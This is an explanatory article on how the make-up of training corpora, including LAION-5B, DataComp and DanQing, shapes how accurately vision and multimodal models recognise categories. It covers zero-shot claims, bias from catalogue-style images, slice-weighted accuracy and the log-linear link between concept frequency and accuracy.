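# Training data coverage and how far a vision model can be trusted on a category it has seen

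## What it means for a model to have seen a category

Image recognition software names, locates or describes what a picture shows. Almost all of it now learns from examples. Developers gather a large collection of images, most with a label or caption, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit those labels or captions. Any model that does image recognition is a recogniser, and the collection it learns from is its training corpus.

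Engineers often say that a recogniser "has seen" a category, such as mugs. Strictly, this means only that the training corpus contained pictures of mugs, not that the recogniser can pick out a mug in somebody's kitchen sink. A corpus could hold a million pictures of mugs, nearly all of them catalogue photographs, which are sellers' images that typically show a well-lit, centred object on a plain background. The same corpus could hold very few field photographs, which are taken where the model will have to work and show that place's clutter, light and wear.

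### How a recogniser learns a category

A supervised classifier works from a fixed list of labels. ImageNet, a research collection that has been the standard test for over a decade, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The network turns each photograph into a string of numbers, and its last layer converts them into one score per label. When a photograph labelled "mug" gets too low a score for "mug", the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise it. After many passes, the network has learned whatever pattern of pixels best separates the pictures labelled "mug" from those under the other 999 labels. Training doesn't include any explanation that mugs have handles or are used for drinking. Adding a category requires more labelled data.

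Contrastive models do not use a fixed list of categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best known, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that places its input as a point in a shared space. In a training batch of N pairs, there are N × N ways to match an image with a text, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction) of the N real pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

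To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes one caption per candidate category, such as "a photo of a mug" and "a photo of a bowl". The text network embeds the captions, the image network embeds the photograph, and the caption whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's is the answer. The user can add new categories by writing captions for them. But the model always ranks one of the supplied captions first, even if none of them fits.

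A multimodal language model answers in free text. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these systems, Vo (2026) divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. The encoder commonly cuts the image into small squares, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and produces an embedding for each. The connecting mechanism passes these embeddings to the language model, which writes its answer one word-piece at a time, predicting each from the image and the text so far. The connection can be very simple. In LLaVA, the open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, it was a single trainable matrix that converted CLIP's image features into the space where the language model represents words.

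"Has seen" is harder to define for a multimodal language model, which may have encountered a category in the encoder's images, in the language model's text, or in the paired examples used to connect the two. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, isolated the effect of the paired examples. They built a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model on a visual encoder that had learned ImageNet's categories, and deleted a few concepts, including pizza and umbrella, from the paired data only. The encoder could already classify these things, and the language model already knew the words. The combined model detected the deleted concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% for a version that kept them in the paired data. In a much smaller captioning model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. The team deliberately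 used an encoder that had not been trained on captions, instead of LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary systems fail this way. It does show that a combined model can fail to name a category that both its encoder and its language model have learned.

### Why "zero-shot" misleads

CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's own training images, matching a well-known supervised classifier that had trained on all of them. Radford and colleagues called this zero-shot performance, a term still in use that is easily misread as meaning that CLIP recognised things it had never seen.

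In work going back to 2008, zero-shot learning meant recognising a category from a description alone, with no training examples of it. For example, a model might recognise a bear from "brown, furry, 4-legged, strong". Radford and colleagues said they were using the term more broadly, for unseen datasets instead of unseen categories. In current usage, a zero-shot test involves no extra training for that test, but the training corpus may well have contained the category.

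Models like CLIP have usually seen the categories they are tested on. *VL-Taboo* (Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2022) counted how often ImageNet's category names occur in LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned images built as a stand-in for CLIP's private training set. Most of the names appeared between 100 and 100,000 times, so a model trained on LAION-400M has probably learned "lion" from pictures of lions. Accuracy was significantly lower when the models were given only descriptions of birds and other animals, without their names, which is close to the older zero-shot test. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a wider set of models, and attributes their strong results largely to the presence of the test concepts in the training data.

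A narrower worry is that the training corpus contained the test images themselves. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's corpus for duplicates of images from 35 test sets. They found a median overlap of 2.2% and estimated that it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1%, so copied test images do not explain CLIP's scores. However, they searched only for near-identical images, and a corpus with few of those can still contain thousands of other photographs of the same kinds of thing.

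The number of times a category's name appears in the training data can also be a misleading measure of coverage. "Crane" occurs about 103,000 times in LAION-400M, but the model that Vogel and colleagues tested recognised none of the pictures in the ImageNet crane category they scored. "European gallinule", a water bird, occurs 18 times, and the model recognised about 70% of its pictures. The likely reason is that "crane" names both a bird and a building machine, and ImageNet has a category for each, so a high count for the word may include few pictures of the one being tested.

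### Coverage across categories and within one

Saying that a corpus "covers mugs" can mean two things. Coverage across categories describes which categories the corpus contains and how many examples it has of each. For mugs, this means whether the corpus has any and how many it has compared with teapots or ladles. Coverage within a category describes how well the pictures of mugs span the ways a mug can look. A mug can be enamel, glass or chipped, and it can be photographed from above, in a hand, under yellow light, half behind a laptop, or with its handle out of sight.

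Both kinds of coverage tend to have a long tail, with a few categories or variants taking up much of the corpus and many others appearing rarely. In *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers had worked almost entirely on the imbalance between categories and neglected the imbalance within them. They use "attribute" for anything that makes two pictures of the same category differ, such as colour, posture, lighting or surroundings. Using everyday photographs with attribute labels, they show that giving every category the same number of pictures leaves the attributes as imbalanced as before. Balancing the attributes as well is nearly impossible because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Ten types of mug, ten views, ten kinds of lighting and ten settings already make 10,000 combinations.

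They explain why this hurts by writing a classifier's confidence in a label as a product of three factors. The first reflects the features that define the thing, such as a dove's feathers. The second is how common the label is in the corpus, which balancing the categories corrects. The third is how common an attribute is among examples of that label, divided by how common it is among everything that shares the same defining features. White feathers are more typical of doves than of feathered things in general, and brown feathers are less typical, so this ratio is lower for a brown dove and the classifier gives it less confidence than a white one. Adding more doves in the same proportions does not change the ratio.

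### Accuracy depends on the mix

A slice is a subset of a category that shares a trait and that engineers score separately, such as mugs seen from above. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. Many of these shifts are changes in how common each slice is.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, set this out formally. They treat both the training data and the test data as mixtures of domains, where a domain is a group of similar examples, such as satellite images from one region. Sometimes the test domains are entirely new. In what they call subpopulation shift, every test domain was present in training and only the proportions differ. Put slices in place of domains, let each picture belong to exactly one slice, and the accuracy of a recogniser on a category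 follows:

accuracy in use = the sum, over all slices, of (share of the slice in use) × (accuracy on the slice)

A test set drawn from the same source as the training corpus gives a different overall accuracy for the category. The model's accuracy on each slice of the category is unchanged, but the average now weights each slice by its share of the training source.

Suppose that 90% of the mug pictures in a source are catalogue photographs and 10% show mugs in use, and that a recogniser gets 98% of the catalogue photographs right and 60% of the others. Its accuracy on the source's own test is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%. In a kitchen where the shares are reversed, the same recogniser's accuracy is 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.8%. The loss of 30.4 points is the 80-point change in shares multiplied by the 38-point difference in accuracy between the two kinds of picture. If the recogniser did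 equally well on both kinds, the mix would make no difference. The problem is also hard to notice in the source's test, because a sample of 100 mugs from it would include only about ten in use.

Accuracy can also differ by more than 20 points between slices of real data. On a WILDS task that involves classifying satellite images by land use, Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, even though the training data included both regions.

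The formula can also help to predict accuracy before deployment. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) starts from a labelled test set and unlabelled images from the place of use. Users write simple rules that assign images to slices, and the method reweights the test results to match the mix of slices in the unlabelled images, much as pollsters reweight respondents to match the electorate. When the slices captured the whole shift, the estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of standard methods. However, the method depends on three demanding conditions. The right label for a given image must be the same in both settings. Any slice that occurs in use must also occur in the labelled test set, because reweighting cannot replace missing results. The slices must also capture whatever differs between the settings. If the mugs in the kitchen are greasier than those in the test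 set and no slice records grease, the estimate can be too high.

Often nobody knows which slices matter. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) treats the problem as a search for a coherent group of images on which the model's average error exceeds its overall average by a set margin. The search needs images from outside the training data, because a large network fits its training examples almost perfectly and its mistakes on them reveal little.

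### The worry since 2011

This concern predates CLIP. In a test they called Name That Dataset, Torralba and Efros (*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, 2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve research datasets, most of which aimed to be as varied as possible, and trained a simple classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Modern networks still reach 82% on three huge web collections, against 33% by chance (Zeng, Yin and Liu, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, 2024). Differences in subject matter could explain much of the 2011 result, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier scored 61%, against 20% by chance. All five datasets included cars, but the pictures differed in kind. One dataset was heavily weighted towards side views, another leaned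 towards racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car.

In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six datasets, using 500 car pictures from each, and tested every classifier on every dataset. Average precision, a score that rewards finding the cars without raising false alarms, was 53.4% when classifiers were tested on their own datasets and 27.5% on the others. For the classifier trained on Caltech-101, a collection of tidy single-object pictures, it fell from 96.9% to 26.7%.

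"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" suggests that dataset bias comes partly from capture bias, the tendency to photograph an object in similar ways. In an image search for "mug", for example, almost all the handles faced right. The paper also lists the choice of which images to collect, inconsistent labels, and too few examples of what falls outside the category as causes. A boat classifier trained on few images of water without boats can learn to recognize the water instead of the boat.

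The algorithms could have been at fault, since people also grow up among a narrow range of things and still recognise a strange car. Torralba and Efros concede this but argue that if a dataset's cars are all racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will conclude that a family saloon seen from the side is a car too. That seems right for the extreme case, but it doesn't establish how much variety is enough. Their experiments also used small datasets and methods now long out of date.

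CLIP in effect relied on a big enough corpus to supply the variety, and this partly worked. On seven test sets with natural distribution shifts, CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap that standard ImageNet models show between their usual accuracy and their accuracy under shift. But on MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, it reached only 88%, worse than a basic statistical method working on raw pixels. CLIP's corpus contained plenty of digitally rendered text but almost no images resembling MNIST's handwriting. Radford and colleagues call it "a naive assumption" to hope for a corpus so varied that nothing falls outside it.

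A training corpus that includes a category may contain very few examples of some kinds of images within it. A list of categories doesn't show these gaps, so someone with only CLIP's list would have had no reason to expect trouble with digits. Concluding from the list that CLIP could recognize digits would have meant assuming that its training data covered every kind of digit image well.

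## What large image collections contain and how it gets there

Software gathers the images for a modern training corpus from web pages and filters them, without a person choosing each one. The best documented case is LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. In *Models All The Way Down* (2024), a visual investigation of the collection, Buschek and Thorp calculated that one person would need 781 years of full-time work to look at every image for one second each.

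### The making of LAION-5B

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The team started from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month, with around 3 billion pages in a recent one. They went through the page code for image tags and kept those with alt text, rather than searching for particular objects such as mugs or lions. Alt text is a short description that a page's author can attach to an image. Screen readers read it aloud to people with impaired vision, and search engines use it to index pictures.

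Requiring alt text already skews the collection. According to Buschek and Thorp, fewer than 40% of images on the web have any, and some kinds of site supply far more than others. Merchants on Shopify, whose software runs online shops, write alt text to rank higher in Google's results. Pinterest, where people collect images on themed boards, takes its captions from alt text, so its users learned to write it. SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, seems to fill it in automatically with the words on the slides. Someone posting a photo of a messy kitchen on a personal blog has much less reason to write alt text.

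Next, language-detection software sorted the captions into English, other languages, and no detectable language. It labeled about 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, which some 300,000 people speak, but most of those that Buschek and Thorp looked at were in English or another language. The group with no detectable language holds 1.27 billion pairs, over a fifth of the collection. When Schuhmann and colleagues inspected a random sample of it, they often found products and places. Many of the captions were just names, sometimes with product tags or search keywords added.

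The team then downloaded the images and discarded texts of fewer than five characters and files smaller than 5 kilobytes. They ran each image and its text through CLIP and computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, keeping English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all others that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. The exact cut-off mattered, because raising it by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16% of those that remained.

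The similarity filter probably helps sellers too. CLIP is likely to give a high score to a shop's picture of a white enamel mug on its own, captioned "white enamel mug". It is likely to give a low score to a family photograph of breakfast captioned "Sunday at Gran's", with the same mug half hidden behind a cereal box. The highest scores went mostly to images with their own caption printed inside them, as on a slide or a poster. Buschek and Thorp do not compare how often shop images and personal photographs passed the filter, so any estimate of the size of this effect would be a guess.

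LAION published a list of links to images, not the image files. Each link comes with the caption, the image's dimensions, the similarity score, and automatic estimates of whether the image is unsafe or carries a watermark. Anyone who trains on LAION-5B downloads the images from the original sites and can use the scores to select a subset. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the collection only for academic research, but developers used it commercially, training the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion partly on it.

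### Many sources, one style

No single vendor dominates LAION-5B by number of image-text pairs. Pinterest is the largest source that Buschek and Thorp name, with nearly 155 million pairs, or about one in forty. Shopify supplies 140 million (2.4%) and SlidePlayer 72 million (about 1.2%), which brings the three to roughly 6% of the total. Only Shopify is a retail platform, and its share comes from many separate shops.

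Subsets can be more concentrated in a few sources. LAION also trained a model to predict how attractive people would find an image, and published collections of images that scored highly. 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's AI* reports on an analysis of 12 million of these images. Almost half came from 100 domains. Pinterest was again the largest source, and shopping sites were well represented, alongside blogs, Flickr and art sites.

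Online sellers photograph their products in similar ways. In *Let's Go Shopping (LGS)*, Bai, Garg and colleagues (2024) gathered 15 million image-text pairs from about 10,000 shopping sites, taking the first listed image for each product. Most are typical catalogue photographs of a single item. A collection drawn from many sellers can therefore be large without having much variety in viewpoint or setting.

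Software that looks for duplicate images can confuse catalogue photographs of different objects. To find duplicates in *MONET*, an open corpus for training image generators, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used a standard method that reduces each image to a 64-bit fingerprint. A pill icon, a shoe and a memory card, each centred on white, had almost identical fingerprints because the method records only the coarse layout of light and dark, which was the same in all three.

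Shops also affect coverage across categories, since they only show what they sell. Bai and colleagues matched their product types to ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found counterparts for 176. The most common product types were clothes and rings.

### Guessing which collection an image came from

Domain counts don't show how the pictures look. For that, the best evidence comes from repeating Torralba and Efros's 2011 dataset-guessing test on modern collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, used three main ones:

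- YFCC100M contains about 100 million images that people uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with minimal filtering.
- Conceptual Captions, in its 12-million-image version, pairs images from across the web with their alt text.
- DataComp-1B has about a billion pairs from Common Crawl, which its makers selected from a pool of 12.8 billion.

"A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias" trained a network to identify which of three large image collections a picture came from, using a million images from each. On 10,000 other images from each collection, the network was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A tiny network with about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

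A network could do this by picking up something trivial, such as the way each collection compresses its files. Liu and He tested this by degrading all the images before training. Accuracy was still 78.1% with heavy blur and 68.4% with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They also ruled out memorisation. When they drew three random samples from YFCC100M and labelled them as different collections, the network could memorise small samples perfectly but did no better than chance on new images.

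Zeng and colleagues then investigated what information the network was using. Their starting point was 82% accuracy on these three collections, from a shorter training run. They reduced every image to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each reduced version.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects (two methods) | 71.0% and 73.2% |
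| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Segmentation map, showing which of 150 kinds of thing each pixel belongs to | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by LLaVA | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around the objects | 61.9% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

The collections differ in subject matter, because they can be told apart using only segmentation maps or captions, which leave out nearly everything else. They also differ in the shapes and arrangement of objects, because outlines gave slightly better results than segmentation maps even though outlines don't identify the objects. Average colour worked mainly because YFCC100M is much darker than the other two collections, which are hard to tell apart by colour alone. White backgrounds may partly explain the difference in brightness.

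Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with synthetic images. They trained a separate image generator on each collection, then trained a network to identify which collection each generated image came from. The network was right 77.6% of the time, close to the result for the original images. A generator therefore reproduces the skew of its training images, and adding its output to a corpus won't automatically fill the gaps. In a second version, a single ready-made generator produced images from the LLaVA captions. Accuracy was 58.1%, so differences in subject matter persisted even after each image was reduced to a sentence and a new image was generated from it.

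### Products on white, or people outdoors

DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image and YFCC100M has the most, with Conceptual Captions in between. Zeng and colleagues had a language model summarise captions from each collection, and it described DataComp's images as single objects or products, such as coffee mugs, often against plain backgrounds. LLaVA's answers to questions about the images themselves confirmed that DataComp has many product displays and white backgrounds but few people. Some of the researchers who played Liu and He's guessing game had also named "white background" and "product" as clues to DataComp.

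YFCC100M is skewed differently, towards outdoor scenes, groups of people, sports and social events, because Flickr's users like to photograph and share them. A mug in YFCC100M is probably more likely to have a table, a hand and other objects around it. That makes the picture closer to a field photograph, but the collection's mug pictures are still not a random sample of how mugs look in use, since people seldom upload pictures of dirty dishes. Conceptual Captions falls between the two, with furnished rooms and social occasions as well as logos and designs.

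Zeng and colleagues explain DataComp's look partly by how its makers filtered it. The makers kept images whose embeddings were close to those of ImageNet images. ImageNet pictures tend to centre on one object, so the images that passed would tend to do the same. The makers also kept images that CLIP matched well with their captions, which lets through more pictures containing text. Zeng and colleagues add that web pages already contain a lot of professional material, such as advertisements and infographics.

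The ImageNet filter is probably not the main reason the network confuses DataComp with LAION, because LAION's makers did not select images for their closeness to ImageNet. Liu and He ran their test on all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and 16 gave an accuracy above 80%. The other four, at 62.8% to 72.1%, were the only ones that included both DataComp and LAION. A network that always recognised the third collection and guessed between these two would score 66.7%, so Liu and He's network could barely tell them apart. Both collections took their images from Common Crawl and filtered them with CLIP. According to Aubin and colleagues, they also have many images in common, which would confuse the network as well.

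Shop pictures are also quite unlike ImageNet's. Bai and colleagues measured a standard ImageNet classifier's average recall, which is the share of images it labels correctly in each category, averaged over the 176 categories that both sources cover. It was 74% for ImageNet's pictures and 46% for the shops'. Making a corpus more like ImageNet would therefore not obviously fill it with shop pictures.

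These differences affect what models learn. Liu and He trained a model without labels on each collection and measured its error on all of them. On every collection, the model trained on that collection had the lowest error. The model trained on YFCC100M had an error score of 1.76 on new images from YFCC100M and 2.67 on images from DataComp. The model trained on DataComp scored 1.77 on DataComp and 2.22 on YFCC100M.

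Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that dataset guessing can only reveal how collections differ from one another. If all three collections had almost no pictures of chipped mugs in dim light, the test would not reveal the shortage. The segmentation and captioning models behind the detailed results were themselves trained on image collections, and may share some of the same gaps.

### Web corpora can still be more varied than ImageNet

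At least one careful comparison found that images within a category are often more varied in a web corpus than in an older, hand-checked dataset. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, searched the captions of LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet's categories, and required each caption to be close in meaning to the category's name and definition. This gave them 822,000 images in 915 categories. In almost two-thirds of the categories, the LAION images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, as measured by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on the LAION images than on ImageNet's. The LAION images did not seem harder in general, since CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2% between the two sets.

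Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to whether selection depends on the image itself or only on its caption. ImageNet's makers paid people to look at each candidate and decide whether it showed the category. An unusual-looking mug is easy to reject, so the accepted images end up resembling one another. A search that uses only the caption "mug" cannot favor typical mugs. A later replica of ImageNet's test set supports this explanation. Its makers recorded how often workers accepted each image, and versions of the replica whose images had lower acceptance rates looked more like the LAION images.

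Shirali and Hardt's argument applies to their own caption search and not to the making of LAION, because the images in LAION-400M had already passed a CLIP filter, which does take the image into account. An unfiltered crawl might be more varied still. But their result is a good reason not to assume that LAION is less varied than ImageNet because it is full of catalogue photographs. LAION can hold many product shots and still show more kinds of mug than a collection in which people approved every picture.

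### Two corpora from 2026

Newer collections are built in much the same way, with more filters. *DanQing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) began with 1.05 billion image-text pairs in Chinese from Common Crawl's 2024 and 2025 snapshots and ended with just under 100 million. About a third of the image downloads failed. Removing near-duplicates eliminated another 130 million pairs in one pass and 54 million in a second. Unlike LAION-5B's similarity filter, DanQing's had an upper limit as well as a lower one, because the highest-scoring images were often dominated by text.

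Two of DanQing's smaller filters could affect coverage within a category. One removed about 19 million images as blurry, which would include many shaky or badly focused field photographs. The other removed about 17 million with too little variation in pixel values, which could include plain product shots. Shen and colleagues do not break these losses down by kind of picture, so it is unclear whether the filters shifted the balance toward field photographs or product shots.

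The largest source is alicdn.com, which belongs to the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba and supplies 3.56% of the images. The search company Baidu follows with 2.65%. The retailers JD.com and Suning and the export marketplace made-in-china.com each supply well under 1%. The 40 largest domains, which also include news, travel and video sites, make up only about 19% of the corpus. This spread, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that DanQing captures daily life, is weak evidence for that because thousands of independent sellers can all photograph a kettle in the same way.

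Aubin and colleagues went further when they built MONET and removed some sources by name. They started from 2.9 billion pairs, nearly all from LAION and COYO, another open web collection. They first dropped small images and those with low scores from LAION's attractiveness model. Only about 3% of the LAION and COYO images remained. The attractiveness model was trained on ratings of AI-generated pictures and of photographs on a competition website, along with 15,000 logos, so it would probably give a low score to a dim phone picture of a dirty mug.

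They later deleted every image whose web address contained the name of a known stock-photo provider. This removed 2.42 million images, or 2.0% of the pool assembled after the first filters. Dreamstime alone accounted for 1.2%, and Shutterstock for 0.19%. They wanted to reduce material from providers with restrictive terms, and the step probably did little to change the style of the corpus. The published list includes stock and news agencies but no shops. A stock photograph that a business had licensed and put on its own website would also pass, unless another filter caught it.

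The finished corpus has 103.8 million images. About 18% come from Flickr and 13% are synthetic. When Aubin and colleagues had a multimodal language model sort 1.5 million of them by style, the largest group was casual photography, ahead of product photography and graphic design. The result is rough because "casual" was a catch-all for everyday photos, but it suggests that commercial images need not be the majority in a corpus that comes mostly from the web, even after filtering for attractiveness.

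### What outsiders know about closed corpora

All of these findings come from collections that anyone can inspect. Many commercial models were trained on private collections, and outsiders often know little about them beyond their size. Schuhmann and colleagues list 1.8 billion pairs for ALIGN and 6.6 billion for BASIC, two later models of the same type as CLIP. Like CLIP's collection, neither is public, so nobody outside the companies can count how many mugs they contain or how many of those mugs are in sinks.

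Models that Schuhmann and colleagues trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to CLIP's accuracy on a wide range of tests, so a corpus of this kind is good enough to produce a model like CLIP. This is only indirect evidence about CLIP's own corpus, which may have a different mix of pictures. LAION's builders also used CLIP to choose which image-text pairs to include, so any blind spots from CLIP's private training data may have carried over into the open collection and the models trained on it.

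Some developers publish a rough breakdown of their training data. Aubin and colleagues cite the figures for Qwen-Image, an image generator with a closed training corpus: 27.4% design, 21.7% objects, 13.6% urban scenes, 12.9% people, 12.5% nature and 7.0% food. These figures give some idea of coverage across broad subjects, but not of the kinds of image within each subject. The objects share could be almost entirely catalogue photographs or include hardly any.

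## How the number of examples of a category affects accuracy

Counting the pictures of a thing in a corpus is useful only if the count predicts how well a model will recognise that thing. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, the broadest test of this, counted how often thousands of things occur in five open corpora of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs each. It then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

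### Three ways to count

The team used "concept" to mean anything a model has to recognise, find or draw in a standard test, such as an object (a goldfish), an action (brushing teeth) or a noun in a test caption. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, leaving out any that appeared in fewer than five test examples.

To count a concept in captions, their software reduced each word to its dictionary form ("mugs" became "mug") and indexed which captions contain each word. For a two-word concept such as "coffee mug", it kept the captions that contain both words. This method is fast but crude, because it would also count a caption about a mug on a coffee table.

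Images can't be searched by word, so the team used an image-tagging model called RAM++ to find the concepts in them. RAM++ compares each image with a language model's descriptions of the concepts and tags every concept it finds.

The main results use a third count, which includes a pair only if the caption mentions the concept and the tagger also finds it in the picture. This should reduce the problem with "crane", which many captions use for a different thing. But if the tagger's own training data contained few wormsnakes, it may miss some of the wormsnakes in LAION, and the count for a rare concept will then be too low.

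### Equal gains need multiplied examples

Across the concepts, accuracy rose in roughly equal steps each time the number of examples was multiplied by the same factor. As a formula:

accuracy = a + b × log(frequency)

Frequency is the number of matching pairs in the corpus. With logarithms to base 10, b is the number of percentage points gained from ten times as many examples, and a is the accuracy the line gives for a single example. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 10 and b is 12:

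| Examples of the category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |

Raising accuracy from 58% to 70% takes 90,000 more examples, and the next 12 points take another 900,000. This is what the paper's title means by "exponential data". The trend can't continue past about 32 million examples, where accuracy would reach 100% with these values.

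The formula also implies that enlarging a corpus without changing its proportions does not narrow the accuracy gap between common and rare categories. Doubling the corpus raises accuracy on every category by b × log(2), or 3.6 points in this example, so a category with 100 times as many examples as another stays 24 points ahead.

The pattern held for all five corpora, for small and large models, and for counts based on captions alone or pictures alone. It also held when CLIP models had to find the right picture for a caption, and for ratings of the generators' images. However, the published graphs show averages over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, so a particular concept may be far above or below the line. The team dropped groups that contained very few concepts, and some of the curves dip slightly for the most common concepts.

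More than two-thirds of concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the corpus, which puts them at the low-accuracy end of the line. The same concepts tend to be rare across corpora. The correlation between the concept counts of two corpora ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, even though the corpora were collected and filtered in very different ways. Merging two web corpora is therefore unlikely to fill many of the gaps in either.

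### A test made of rare things

To test models directly on rare concepts, the team picked the 290 that appeared least often across the corpora, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. For this test, called "Let It Wag!", they downloaded about 130,000 pictures, spread evenly over the concepts, and checked the labels by hand.

All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on a set of rare concepts than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Some of this drop may have causes other than rarity. A wormsnake looks much like other small brown snakes, and the rare set probably includes more categories that are hard to tell apart than ImageNet does.

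The results also include some evidence against the paper's more pessimistic interpretation. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with an extra 1.58 points on Let It Wag!, so the gap shrank by 0.58 points. At that rate, closing a 10-point gap would take about 17 more points on ImageNet, which is a lot for a model that already scores 75% or 80%. Still, the values of a and b in the formula evidently depend on the model, and better models may learn more from the few examples they have.

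These models are from 2024 and earlier. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but whether frequency itself drives accuracy still matters for newer models.

### Does frequency cause the accuracy?

A correlation between frequency and accuracy could have other causes. A corpus with many pictures of goldfish is more likely to include some that closely resemble the test pictures, and those few could account for the whole correlation. To check this, the team removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a corpus of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with concept frequency along the same kind of line.

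The line might also have reflected the web's particular mix of subjects, so the team examined models trained on SynthCI-30M, a corpus of 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix. They found the same pattern there.

Neither check accounts for how hard a category is to recognise. People may photograph and name some things more often partly because they are distinctive, and distinctive things are also easier to recognise. Frequency would then predict accuracy even if extra examples did little to improve it.

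In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) counted how often ImageNet's category names occur in the data used to train LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model, to connect pictures with text. The model correctly named 82.7% of pictures in categories whose names occurred more than 10,000 times, and 3.0% in categories whose names occurred fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between occurrences and accuracy was 0.76.

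The categories that were rare in LLaVA-1.5's training data were not visually harder to recognize. Zhang and colleagues checked this using CLIP, whose encoder LLaVA uses to process images, and found no correlation between CLIP's accuracy on the categories and their frequency in LLaVA's data. When they trained LLaVA further on ImageNet, which has a similar number of pictures for each category, its accuracy rose from 22.8% to 85.7% and the strong correlation between frequency and accuracy disappeared.

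They also found that LLaVA already had most of the necessary visual information. A simple classifier that they trained on the numbers in the model's last layer identified 77.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but the model had not learned to turn that information into the right word. Training it on captions that mentioned the category's name worked nearly as well as training it on direct questions and answers. On a test of flower species, captions reached 92.0% accuracy, compared with 97.6% for questions and answers.

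The 3.0% figure somewhat exaggerates the failure, because Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the category's exact name. A model that called a Border collie "a dog" got no credit. Models probably fall back on a general word most often for rarely mentioned categories.

The most direct test for causation is to remove a category's examples and measure the effect. Gideoni and colleagues deleted pizza, umbrella and a few other concepts from the paired data. Besides the two captioning models, they trained a small retrieval model, which picks the best match for a picture from 1,000 prompts, one per ImageNet category. It found the deleted concepts in 3.8% of test pictures, compared with 81.0% when trained on the full data.

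Their large model's mistakes suggest that it registered the objects' appearance well enough. It described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a colourful kite. It still named a toothbrush correctly in at least one picture, although the team had deleted that concept too. The averages are imprecise because they cover few concepts. For the large model, the 95% confidence interval for deleted concepts is 11.9% to 32.8%, still far below the 80.0% to 94.1% for the full data.

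These experiments make it hard to argue that frequency is only a proxy for difficulty, at least where a model has to learn to connect a picture with a name. They don't establish that the logarithmic relationship between frequency and accuracy is causal, because Gideoni and colleagues compared only two conditions, no examples and the usual number. Measuring how accuracy changes between them would require training many models with 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of the same concept and keeping everything else constant.

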